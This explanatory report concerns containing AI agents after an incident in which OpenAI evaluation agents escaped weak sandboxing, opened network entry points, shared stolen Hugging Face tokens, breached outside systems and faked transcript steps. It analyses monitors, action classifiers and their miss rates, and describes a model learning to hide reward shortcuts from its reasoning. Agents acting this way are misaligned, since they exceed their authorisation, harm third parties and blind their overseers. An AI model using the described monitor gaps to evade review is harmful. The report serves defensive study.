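- High-risk tasks may not reach the internet, either directly or through another service. They can use only a service that supplies stored copies of web content, and only where a task needs it.
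- Code from these tasks has to run in a virtual machine, which separates it from the computer underneath. In July, agents had broken out of weaker isolation.
- Two independent layers of network controls surround each high-risk task, so an agent that defeats one still faces the other.
- Tasks cannot change their own network limits. On 19 July, agents had created new entry points that may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet.

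All of these are preventive containment measures. OpenAI also tested whether better instructions would help. When the models ran with the software and standing instructions that its customers' models receive, their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell as much as a hundredfold. Even a hundredfold reduction would have left seven of the 700 attackers, and it took only one agent to find the Hugging Face tokens and share them with the rest.

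OpenAI now also requires responders to pause the activity after the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false positive. On 27 June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule might not have stopped the run, because the responders had found an explanation for the port sweep and could have classed it as harmless. OpenAI is therefore defining which behaviour requires escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who may stop a run or approve its restart.

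The main drawback is slower research. In August, OpenAI paused some of the training of its newest models while it strengthened their environments, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. The executives reportedly cited the same pressure to avoid delays when they turned down the employees' warnings, so the company may be tempted to relax the limits once attention to the incident fades.

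In late August, OpenAI was still putting some of the limits in place and had not published any test of whether its strongest models could get around them. It had tested the old sandbox, but its agents escaped through flaws that nobody had known about. The service that supplies web content deserves the closest attention because, like Artifactory, it sits between isolated agents and the internet, and some lower-risk tasks may use it to fetch live pages if OpenAI approves.

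## Isolating machines and accounts automatically

At Hugging Face, a weekend passed before a person responded to the alerts, and OpenAI took its first step more than five hours after an alert. Automatic isolation disconnects a machine or locks an account when an alert fires, without waiting for a person. It can take effect in minutes, but because nobody has checked the alert, it may isolate the wrong machine or account. It also fails if the intruder has already moved elsewhere.

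### Microsoft's automatic attack disruption

Microsoft Defender, a widely used security product, includes a feature called automatic attack disruption. According to Microsoft's documentation, the feature first combines signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud services into a single incident. It then identifies the machines and accounts that the attacker controls, and finally restricts them without waiting for approval.

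| Action | Effect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Contain device | Other computers running Defender refuse to communicate with the suspect one | Protects only those computers |
| Isolate device | The suspect computer drops its own connections, except to security services | Works only on workstations that run Defender |
| Disable user | The directory that manages logins suspends the account | Depends on Defender having access to that directory |
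| Contain user | Computers running Defender block the account | The account still works elsewhere |

trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* explains that containing a laptop in a café does nothing, because no other protected computers are nearby to block its connections. Isolation still works because the laptop cuts itself off.

Microsoft added automatic isolation to Defender in May 2026 as a preview for workstations only. On critical servers, such as the domain controllers that check logins across a Windows network, Defender blocks only certain traffic, because disconnecting them could stop the whole organisation from working. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked mostly on servers, where full isolation would not have been available.

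### 128 seconds at QNET

Microsoft has published a detailed timeline of one isolation, at the direct-selling company QNET. An employee opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to download more malware.

| Time | Step | Seconds since detection |
|---|---|---|
| 09:23:20 | Two detection engines flag the activity | 0 |
| 09:25:02 | Defender decides to isolate the computer | 102 |
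| 09:25:16 | The isolation procedure starts | 116 |
| 09:25:28 | The computer is isolated | 128 |

Deciding took 80% of the time, even with no person involved. Microsoft saw no further malicious activity and no sign that the attack had spread.

The 128 seconds are the time to contain, which excludes dwell time. In Microsoft's timeline, the employee opened the file between 08:30 and 09:22, but in its list of attack techniques, this happened at about 09:23:20. The attacker may have had between a few seconds and 53 minutes before detection. In the worst case, isolation came 55 minutes after the employee opened the file, almost twice the average criminal breakout time.

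In the earlier example, an agent taking two actions a second completed 3,600 actions during one minute of detection and 29 minutes of human response. If isolation replaced the human response and took 128 seconds, the agent would complete 376 actions, about 90% fewer. Isolation would still be too slow to save a database that the agent can delete in ten seconds.

Other published times are similar and also come from Microsoft. Cyber Security News reports that Defender halts ransomware in three minutes on average, but doesn't say when the measurement starts. It also describes an attack in early 2024 in which Defender acted within two minutes of detection. In a less flattering example, which trackr.live takes from Microsoft's 2023 launch announcement, Defender blocked a ransomware attack about 30 minutes after it began. Microsoft chose these cases, so they show what Defender can do but not how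 often it does so.

### How often an isolation would be wrong

Attacks are so rare among everyday events that most of an accurate detector's alerts can be false alarms. Suppose a company's systems record a million events a day, ten of which are attacks. A detector catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless events. If every flag triggers an isolation, the company carries out about 1,000 mistaken isolations a day and about ten correct ones.

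The share of isolations that are right is:

pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of events that are attacks, c is the share of attacks the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless events it wrongly flags.

| Harmless events wrongly flagged | Right isolations a day | Wrong isolations a day | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
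| 1 in 1 million | 9.9 | 1 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 million | 9.9 | 0.1 | 99% |

Catching every attack instead of 99% of them would barely change these shares. Almost everything depends on the false flags.

Requiring two signs of an attack at once can reduce false flags. If two detectors each wrongly flag one harmless event in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will flag the same harmless event once in a million. If each catches 99% of attacks and their misses are also independent, both will flag 98% of attacks. In practice the errors are rarely independent, because an administrator's unusual script may set off both detectors. Waiting for a second sign can also give the attacker more time.

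Microsoft says at least 99% of the detections behind its containment actions are correct. In the example, that would mean one wrong isolation every ten days. In a quieter company with only one real attack every ten days, the same detector would still make about one wrong isolation in that time, so about half of its isolations would be wrong. trackr.live calls the 99% a design target and notes that Microsoft has not published an overall false-positive rate.

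Most security alerts are too unreliable to trigger an isolation. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites a four-year study of SOCs that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts related to real attacks, so isolating a machine for each one would almost always be a mistake.

### Hutchins's case for isolating first

Some kinds of alert are much more reliable than others. In MalwareTech, Marcus Hutchins gives the example of credential dumping, in which an attacker copies passwords, or scrambled versions called hashes, from a computer's memory. Employees almost never set off these alerts in their normal work. Hutchins argues that such an alert should immediately quarantine the machine and lock the affected credentials, before anyone investigates. Most security products for workstations and servers can already do this without generative AI.

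Automatic quarantine addresses the earlier objection that even instant triage is too slow if removing the intruder then takes 30 minutes. The organisation has already decided what to do, so quarantine can start without a discussion between departments.

Hutchins also points out that an organisation can reconnect a computer but cannot undo a ransomware attack, which applies the reversibility test to the defender's own actions. If the company waits, it could lose its network, which is worse than the working time an employee usually loses to a mistaken quarantine.

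He considers quarantine the second-best defence, after making the credentials impossible to steal. Credential Guard, a Windows feature, keeps login secrets in a protected area that the main operating system cannot read. Another feature, LAPS, gives each computer a different local administrator password, so a password stolen from one does not work on the others. These measures work however fast the attacker is, and an attempt to steal the credentials can still trigger an alert. But they protect only certain Windows credentials, and would not have protected the token that the agent at PocketOS found in an ordinary file.

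### The dispute over AI-run SOCs

Some companies sell "AI SOCs", in which AI agents do much of the analysts' work and may choose the response. The usual argument for them is speed. eyalh (2026), in *Disrupt AWS attacks automatically in Microsoft Sentinel*, writes that attacks spread within minutes and that the attacker has often moved on by the time anyone investigates. SANS quotes Google's Royal Hansen as saying defenders need the same automation as attackers. But Hansen's examples are tools that find and repair software flaws, so they are better evidence for using AI in prevention than for letting it run the response.

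*BlueSTAR* offers more direct evidence, from scripted attacks on live test networks. Its design combines fixed rules, which respond quickly to familiar threats, with a language model that examines the rest. In one attack, the intruder kept logging in with a stolen credential because the rules ended each session but never blocked the credential. The language model, which had a record of the earlier responses, detected that they had failed and restricted the credential.

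In another test, the intruder asked a domain controller for a copy of every account's password hash. Domain controllers routinely send each other the same data, so a rule that blocked every such request would disrupt normal work. The system lost all five protected files when it used rules alone, but saved all five with the language model, which could assess the request alongside other evidence.

The same researchers found that a language model can perform very badly as a defender when working from raw logs. GPT-4o mini issued 469 actions in a dry run, and 313 of them would have isolated the defender's own machine. Only 3.8% were correct. The more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 got none right in a smaller sample. When software first condensed the logs into a short list of suspicious accounts and certificates, the language model issued four actions, all correct.

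Models can also recognise an attack and still respond badly. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models on 40 simulated incidents each. They identified the real threat whenever they acted, but in 45 to 82.5% of the incidents they also took at least one wrong containment action. GPT-5.2 acted soonest and made such mistakes most often. Instructions hidden in the evidence also influenced the models' actions, in 15 to 25% of cases for the most effective type. The four models are about a year old, and newer ones may be more careful.

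*The Fatal Flaw of AI-First Security Agents*, by the cyber insurer Coalition, argues that waiting for an AI model to reason delays containment of an attack. Coalition says logs typically take two to ten minutes to arrive before the model can start reasoning. If the model is only 85% sure, customers tend to refer the decision to a person. Coalition sells a competing product that relies mainly on rules and reaches a verdict in a median of 754 milliseconds. That figure excludes the wait for logs, so the product's speed advantage is smaller than it looks.

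Hutchins adds that defence is harder than attack for an AI agent. An attacking agent needs only one route that works and usually finds out immediately whether a step succeeded. A defending agent has to read far more data, work out what the attacker has reached and avoid disrupting the business. He also calls AI SOCs unproven because few real attackers use AI agents. The NCSC has since reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, which weakens his premise but does not show that AI SOCs can stop such attacks.

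The evidence favours using rules for alerts that are rarely wrong and a model for ambiguous ones. BlueSTAR and Coalition's product both divide the work roughly this way.

### Tests against automated attackers

Prinos and Brush of Horizon3.ai tested Defender against their company's NodeZero, a commercial program that carries out attacks without human direction. In early trials on their eight-machine network, Defender locked accounts, isolated machines and stopped the attacks almost completely. But alerts had built up from previous runs, so Defender was treating the machines as high-risk. A real attacker arriving for the first time would not face a system in that state.

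In the later runs, Defender's automatic containment blocked essentially only one account, the one NodeZero used to get in. NodeZero could still use the others, including administrator accounts. Defender's behaviour also changed without anyone altering its settings. It recorded 111 containment events in one baseline attack and 991 in another two days later. A company that tests its automatic response once could therefore see it behave very differently later the same week.

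*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents as both attackers and defenders. The attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, had an hour to collect flags from simulated networks.

| Defence | Flags taken, 6-machine network | Flags taken, 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One AI defender on a single machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30, depending on the machine |
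| An AI defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One AI defender controlling all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

These results mostly show the value of prevention rather than of AI-run response. On the smaller network, the defender controlling all the machines secured them within three minutes, whereas the attacker had needed 29 minutes to take its first flag when the network was undefended. On the larger network, the successful defenders blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. This had no downside for the defenders because nobody was trying to work on these networks.

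On a more realistic company network, where the defenders had a 30-minute head start, Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the number of compromised machines by 45%. A smaller model detected the attacker ten times as fast, but it didn't replace stolen credentials and locked itself out of the network. Against the smaller model, the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

Automatic isolation also depends on an alert firing. When the AI Security Institute ran AI agents against a copy of its own systems, a basic commercial alerting product flagged none of their activity. Nobody seems to have published the most useful test, which would be to run the same AI agent against the same network with a commercial product's automatic isolation on and then off.

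### What isolation misses

Isolating a laptop doesn't stop an attacker from using its owner's stolen password on another machine, and locking the account doesn't stop malware already running on the laptop. Microsoft therefore recommends using the two measures together, but that is not enough if the attacker has other accounts.

Microsoft (2026) describes such a case at a large educational institution. On the second day of the attack, Defender blocked five compromised accounts and stopped thousands of access attempts. The attacker returned on the fifth day with other privileged accounts and tried to spread ransomware through Group Policy, the Windows system for changing settings on many computers at once. The attacker used one policy to switch off security software. Defender then paused new policies, about ten minutes before the attacker created the policy that carried the ransomware.

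No computer received the ransomware through Group Policy, but the attacker was also sending it directly over the network. Defender protected about 97% of the targeted computers. Microsoft counts 700 computers as saved, and if those are the 97%, the attacker encrypted about 20. The first automatic response had gained the institution three days, enough time for people to replace every privileged credential, but Microsoft does not say how they used that time.

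Several simultaneous footholds cause a similar problem. SANS reports that in the July attack on Hugging Face, a single foothold grew into a parallel attack that used stolen service-account tokens, which programs use to log in. Isolating one server would have left the agents on the others. If an agent can use such a token to reach a new machine every two minutes, a defence that takes 128 seconds to isolate each one will never catch up, but cancelling the token would stop the spread.

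Isolation also cannot reverse what an attacker has already done, such as deleting a database or copying passwords. Microsoft describes an attack on a public sector organisation in June 2025. Within a day of breaking in, the attacker used a privileged account to copy the credentials of the whole Windows directory. Defender blocked accounts as the attacker used them, but the attacker switched to others and later got into at least 14 more servers by trying passwords that people had reused.

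Microsoft then activated predictive shielding, a feature that restricts accounts an attacker has probably stolen but not yet used. It blocked one of the most powerful administrator accounts in time, and the attack ended on 28 July. This suggests that defenders should lock every account exposed on a compromised machine, though a single case cannot show that the feature made the attacker give up.

### The cost of a wrong isolation

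Whether to isolate automatically depends on the cost of a mistake as well as its probability. Suppose isolating a machine immediately in a real attack, instead of waiting for a person, saves $1 million. If wrongly isolating an employee's laptop costs $500, isolation is worthwhile when at least about one alert in 2,000 is right. If wrongly isolating a hospital's admissions server costs $250,000, at least one in five must be right. The detector that is right 1% of the time would be good enough for the laptop but not for the server. Even so, a company would soon switch the system off if it wrongly isolated 1,000 laptops a day.

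Attackers can also cause wrong isolations on purpose. In *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, Enriquez (2026) triggered high-confidence detections to make the defence lock out its own users. According to a press report reposted on longform.social, Defender disabled all 18 accounts on Enriquez's test network, including the domain administrator's, which made the network's login system inaccessible. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper.

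This was a laboratory demonstration, and there seems to be no public account of Defender shutting down a live organisation in this way, though companies have little reason to publicise such failures. Enriquez recommends special safeguards for privileged accounts. One option is an emergency administrator account that the software cannot lock, with a password stored offline.

Releasing a wrongly isolated computer can also take longer than expected. According to trackr.live, a laptop that sends all its traffic through a company VPN may lose contact with Defender once isolated, so the release command may not reach it. On Macs and Linux computers, users get no message explaining why the network has stopped working. The help desk therefore needs a way to recognise an isolated computer and a tested procedure for releasing it.

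### Who authorises it in advance

A global or security administrator sets how much Defender may do on each group of devices without approval. The names of the settings can be misleading. According to Microsoft, the "semi" level still allows attack disruption without manual approval, and only "no automated response" excludes devices from it. Administrators also need to check other automated systems, because a program that regularly reactivates all current employees' accounts could unlock one that Defender has just blocked.

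The technical team should not make these choices alone, because an interruption mostly affects other parts of the organisation. trackr.live recommends that the business decide which machines the software must never isolate, such as a tablet used in surgery, and sign the list. An organisation that runs AI agents needs a similar agreement for the agents' accounts, since locking one may stop every process that depends on it. The software will not block an attacker who uses an exempt machine or account, so someone has to be on call to respond to alerts about it.

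## Automated review of an agent's reasoning and actions

An organisation that runs its own AI agents can see much more than the victim of an outside attack. It can record every command an agent gives, and often the reasoning behind it, and have another AI model review both. A review that follows the action is a detective control, and someone still has to respond before the harm occurs. The same review can prevent the harm if the agent has to wait for approval before acting.

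### Review after the action

A chain-of-thought monitor is a program, usually another AI model, that reads an agent's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. The one that OpenAI describes in its technical report on the July 2026 incident also reads the agent's actions. It works in four steps:

1. The agent works without interruption while the system records its reasoning and actions.
2. The monitor searches the record for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage or attempts to get around security controls.
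3. When something concerning surfaces, the system notifies security and research staff. OpenAI's goal is to do this within 30 minutes.
4. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and the responders then follow the 30-minute rule on pausing described earlier.

If the notification and the responders each take the full half hour, the agent can keep acting for an hour after the problem surfaces. At the earlier example's rate of two actions a second, it would complete 7,200 actions. An hour would have been quick enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took more than 11 hours from the first disclosed files to their first command, but too slow at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds. OpenAI ultimately aims to shut agents down automatically in severe cases, but the shutdown would still come after the first harmful action.

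Reviewing later does not slow the agent, and it lets the monitor judge a long series of actions together, such as the customer service agent's 50,000 lookups in the earlier example.

The weakness of automated review is that several steps must all succeed. Suppose a monitor covers 90% of an organisation's agents and flags 90% of their serious misconduct. Staff look at 90% of those flags in time, and stop the agent in 90% of those cases. The organisation then stops only about 66% of serious misconduct in time.

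The first of these steps failed in July. OpenAI's monitors already covered many of its large training runs and a "significant majority" of its internal use of coding agents, but OpenAI acknowledges that they did not run on the evaluations behind the incident. The company now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. OpenAI has reported that its monitor for coding agents flagged every case that employees had flagged. This is weak evidence that the monitor misses few cases, because employees may notice only the obvious ones.

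### Holding an action until a reviewer approves it

Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked the user to approve commands and file changes. In its newer "auto mode", a second AI model takes over most of these decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the procedure:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can check them through version control.
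2. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, wait for a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block them. It first gives a quick yes or no, and blocks when in doubt.
3. If the quick check objects, the classifier considers the action again, this time reasoning about it before it decides.
4. If it still objects, the action does not run. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to step in. If the agent is running unattended, the program ends.

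The classifier has to decide both whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" and it tries to delete branches from a shared server, the classifier should block the deletion, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. It should also block an agent that gets a login error and starts searching for other credentials. The agent at PocketOS did this before it deleted the database, so such a classifier would have had two chances to stop it.

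A command held for review cannot delete anything until the review is over, however long that takes. In Schwartau's rule, P > D + R, the protection lasts as long as the review, so the reviewer cannot be too late, although it can still misjudge the command. The chance of preventing a harmful action is the chance that it goes to review multiplied by the chance that the reviewer recognises it. If 95% of harmful actions go to review and the reviewer recognises 89% of those, it prevents about 85% of all harmful actions, however fast the agent works.

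Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long session inside the company in which Claude tried to kill processes in about 2,000 pods, the units in which a cluster runs its programs. Claude also queued deletions that would have taken hundreds of processors from running training jobs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran, whereas a later review could only have reported the damage.

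### Delay, computing and false positives

Anthropic does not publish how long a review takes, but suppose an agent takes an action every half second and waits one second for each review. Reviewing every action would triple the time the work takes. If only one action in ten needs a review, the work takes 20% longer. If a person reviews those actions instead and needs 30 seconds for each, the work takes seven times as long as it would without review.

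The two-stage design saves computation because the slower reasoning runs only on actions that the quick check has flagged, which in Anthropic's test included 8.5% of the harmless ones. Both stages receive the same input apart from the final instruction, so the second can reuse most of the first stage's computation. Anthropic describes the overhead as a small number of extra tokens per action, and in August it stopped charging most subscribers for them.

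The second stage also reduces false positives. In a test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the quick check alone would have blocked about 850 harmless actions, while the two stages together would have blocked about 40. A wrong block usually leads to only one retry, but the blocks add up in a long session. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 5,000 reviewed actions, or about 42 minutes at two actions a second.

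Adding the second stage reduces false positives but increases misses. Anthropic also tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The quick check alone missed 6.6% of them, and the two stages together missed 17%. To protect a database that nobody could restore, an organisation might reasonably use only the quick check and accept the extra interruptions.

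### How much reviewers miss

Published miss rates for Claude Code's auto mode range from under 6% to 81%, depending on the test. The 81% comes from an outside test built from ambiguous situations, reported in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The other figures come from Anthropic.

| Reviewer | Test | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 52 real actions beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
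| Auto mode, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Paid human testers, August 2026 | The same 1,053 commands | 86% |
| Auto mode after improvements, August 2026 | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | 7% |
| Auto mode, outside test | 128 ambiguous scenarios | 81% |

The 17% is the most realistic of these figures because the actions came from real work, but it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Even at 17%, an agent that made three dangerous attempts would have a 43% chance of getting at least one through, if the misses were independent. The rule that a person steps in after repeated blocks is therefore an important part of the design.

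People approving commands one by one were far worse than the classifier at catching dangerous ones. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, so asking them as well would have added very little.

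The testers might have been more careful with their own code than they were in a test environment. But Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests in real work, which suggests that many don't read each one closely. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose the mode themselves and may have used auto mode for different work.

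Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is consistent with the study, because someone who checks one important change a week is better placed to judge it than someone facing their fiftieth request of the day. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, a question the user can easily settle.

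### OpenAI's tests on the July records

OpenAI offers customers a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. In "auto-review" mode, another model checks each action that needs elevated permissions before it runs. If the action is risky, the model blocks it or asks the user. This reviewer was not running in the July evaluations. OpenAI later applied it to records of some of the runs involved and found that it would have flagged "most of the dangerous actions in each tested rollout" (a rollout is one agent's run).

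The result is encouraging but vague. "Most" could mean 55% or 95%, and OpenAI does not say how many runs it tested or how many harmless actions the reviewer would have flagged. About 700 agents joined the attack and shared what they found, so a single missed action could have helped all of them.

A test by Trajectory Labs gives a clearer figure for a different threat, prompt injection. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with auto-review, so auto-review stopped roughly 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI has since released a new version of auto-review. No attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves.

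In OpenAI's other test, mentioned earlier, the company's production software and instructions cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold, compared with the lighter instructions it gives research models. OpenAI writes that the tendency "can drop" this far, so the figure is a best case rather than an average. Its technical report credits the ChatGPT setup in one place and the Codex setup in another.

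This 100-fold drop comes from the production setup, not from review. The setup makes an agent less likely to attempt an attack, and a reviewer stops attempts that still occur, so the two should work well together. However, when attacks are rarer, a larger share of the reviewer's alarms will be false.

### Would the alert have come a day early?

OpenAI claims that the chain-of-thought monitor it had deployed by late August "would have caught the initial relevant activity" if it had been running in July, and would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face's systems.

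The claim is about the breach, not the agents' first contact with Hugging Face. Agents had tried to fetch material from the site on 8 July, three days before the breach. In late May, agents in unrelated research used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository there.

OpenAI does not give the time of the hypothetical alert or say which action would have triggered it. If OpenAI dates the breach from when a Hugging Face server disclosed its files, at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, the alert would have come before 04:38 on 10 July, at least five hours before an agent shared the 14 Hugging Face user tokens. If OpenAI dates the breach from the first command on a Hugging Face server, the alert could have come as late as 16:07 on 10 July, more than six hours after the agents had shared the tokens. In either case, it might have come too late for the Modal customer whose program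 the agents took over on 9 July.

The claim is plausible. Agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July, about 76 hours before the file disclosure, so the monitor could have missed the first two days of misconduct and still given a day's warning. The agents also wrote openly about what they were doing, and one noted that attacking Hugging Face with a leaked token was "arguably unauthorized". But nobody outside OpenAI appears to have confirmed the claim, and the investigation by Greenblatt and the METR researchers did not extend to checking OpenAI's report.

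A day would have been ample time to stop the evaluations if the responders had taken the alert seriously. On 27 June, an alert from another tool led OpenAI's staff to the right evaluation, but they let it continue. The claim therefore depends as much on the new rule about pausing as on the monitor.

### Why hindsight flatters a monitor

After the incident, OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour the investigation had found, and used the improved monitor to review old records. OpenAI does not say how much of that improvement went into the deployed system behind the one-day claim. A monitor adjusted to catch a known attack should do well on that attack, but the next one may look different.

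Testing a monitor on records of an incident also doesn't measure its false positives. A monitor that raised an alarm on every run would have caught the July agents on the first day, but staff would soon have stopped reading its alerts. OpenAI reviewed millions of other runs for misconduct but published no false positive rate for them. Without that rate, it is unclear whether the page to staff on 9 or 10 July would have been the only one that week or one of hundreds.

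Testing an action reviewer on old recordings poses another problem, because they do not show how an agent would have responded to being blocked. If the reviewer had blocked an agent's first attempt in July, the agent might have given up, in which case the test understates the reviewer's benefit. But these agents rarely gave up, so it might instead have found an approach that the reviewer did not recognise.

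A fairer test uses attacks that the developers have never seen, because a test on known attacks can greatly overstate an improvement. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set that had got past auto mode. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on a second set that Apollo had withheld. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

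### When the written reasoning stops being honest

A chain-of-thought monitor can catch only what the agent's reasoning reveals, and training can change how much it reveals, even by accident. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* described a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

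During training, the share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in its reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with that 26% rise. It would have mentioned 89 at the start and 80 at the end, so a monitor that relied on these mentions would have reported a fall of about 10% even though the model was taking more shortcuts. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46.

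In a comparable run without the penalty, the mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. This was one small run and not part of any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. Earlier experiments at OpenAI also found that models learn to hide their intent when training penalises what a monitor reads in their reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

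A company can use a monitor's alarms to stop an agent or repair a faulty task, but training the model to avoid those alarms may make the monitor useless. This matters for OpenAI, which plans more automated scoring during training to discourage misconduct. It does not say whether it will score the model's written reasoning or only its actions.

Reasoning may become less informative even without such a penalty. In the OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues warn that other changes in training, or larger models, could have this effect. There are already signs of it, as GPT-6 Astra can do more without writing out its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol can. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) says it is important to prepare for losing this kind of monitoring altogether.

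An agent is less able to talk its way past a reviewer that checks its actions than one that checks its reasoning. Anthropic's classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions, so the agent cannot persuade it with a good excuse. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's own messages and the results of its actions made the classifier worse at spotting actions that went too far. However, the classifier may miss an agent whose individual actions look harmless but whose reasoning reveals a harmful plan. Anthropic therefore regards the two kinds of review as complementary.

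The record of actions also has to be accurate, since some of the July agents faked steps in their transcripts. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. An organisation can protect its own logs by having the system that carries out the commands record them, and by storing that record where the agent has no permission to write.
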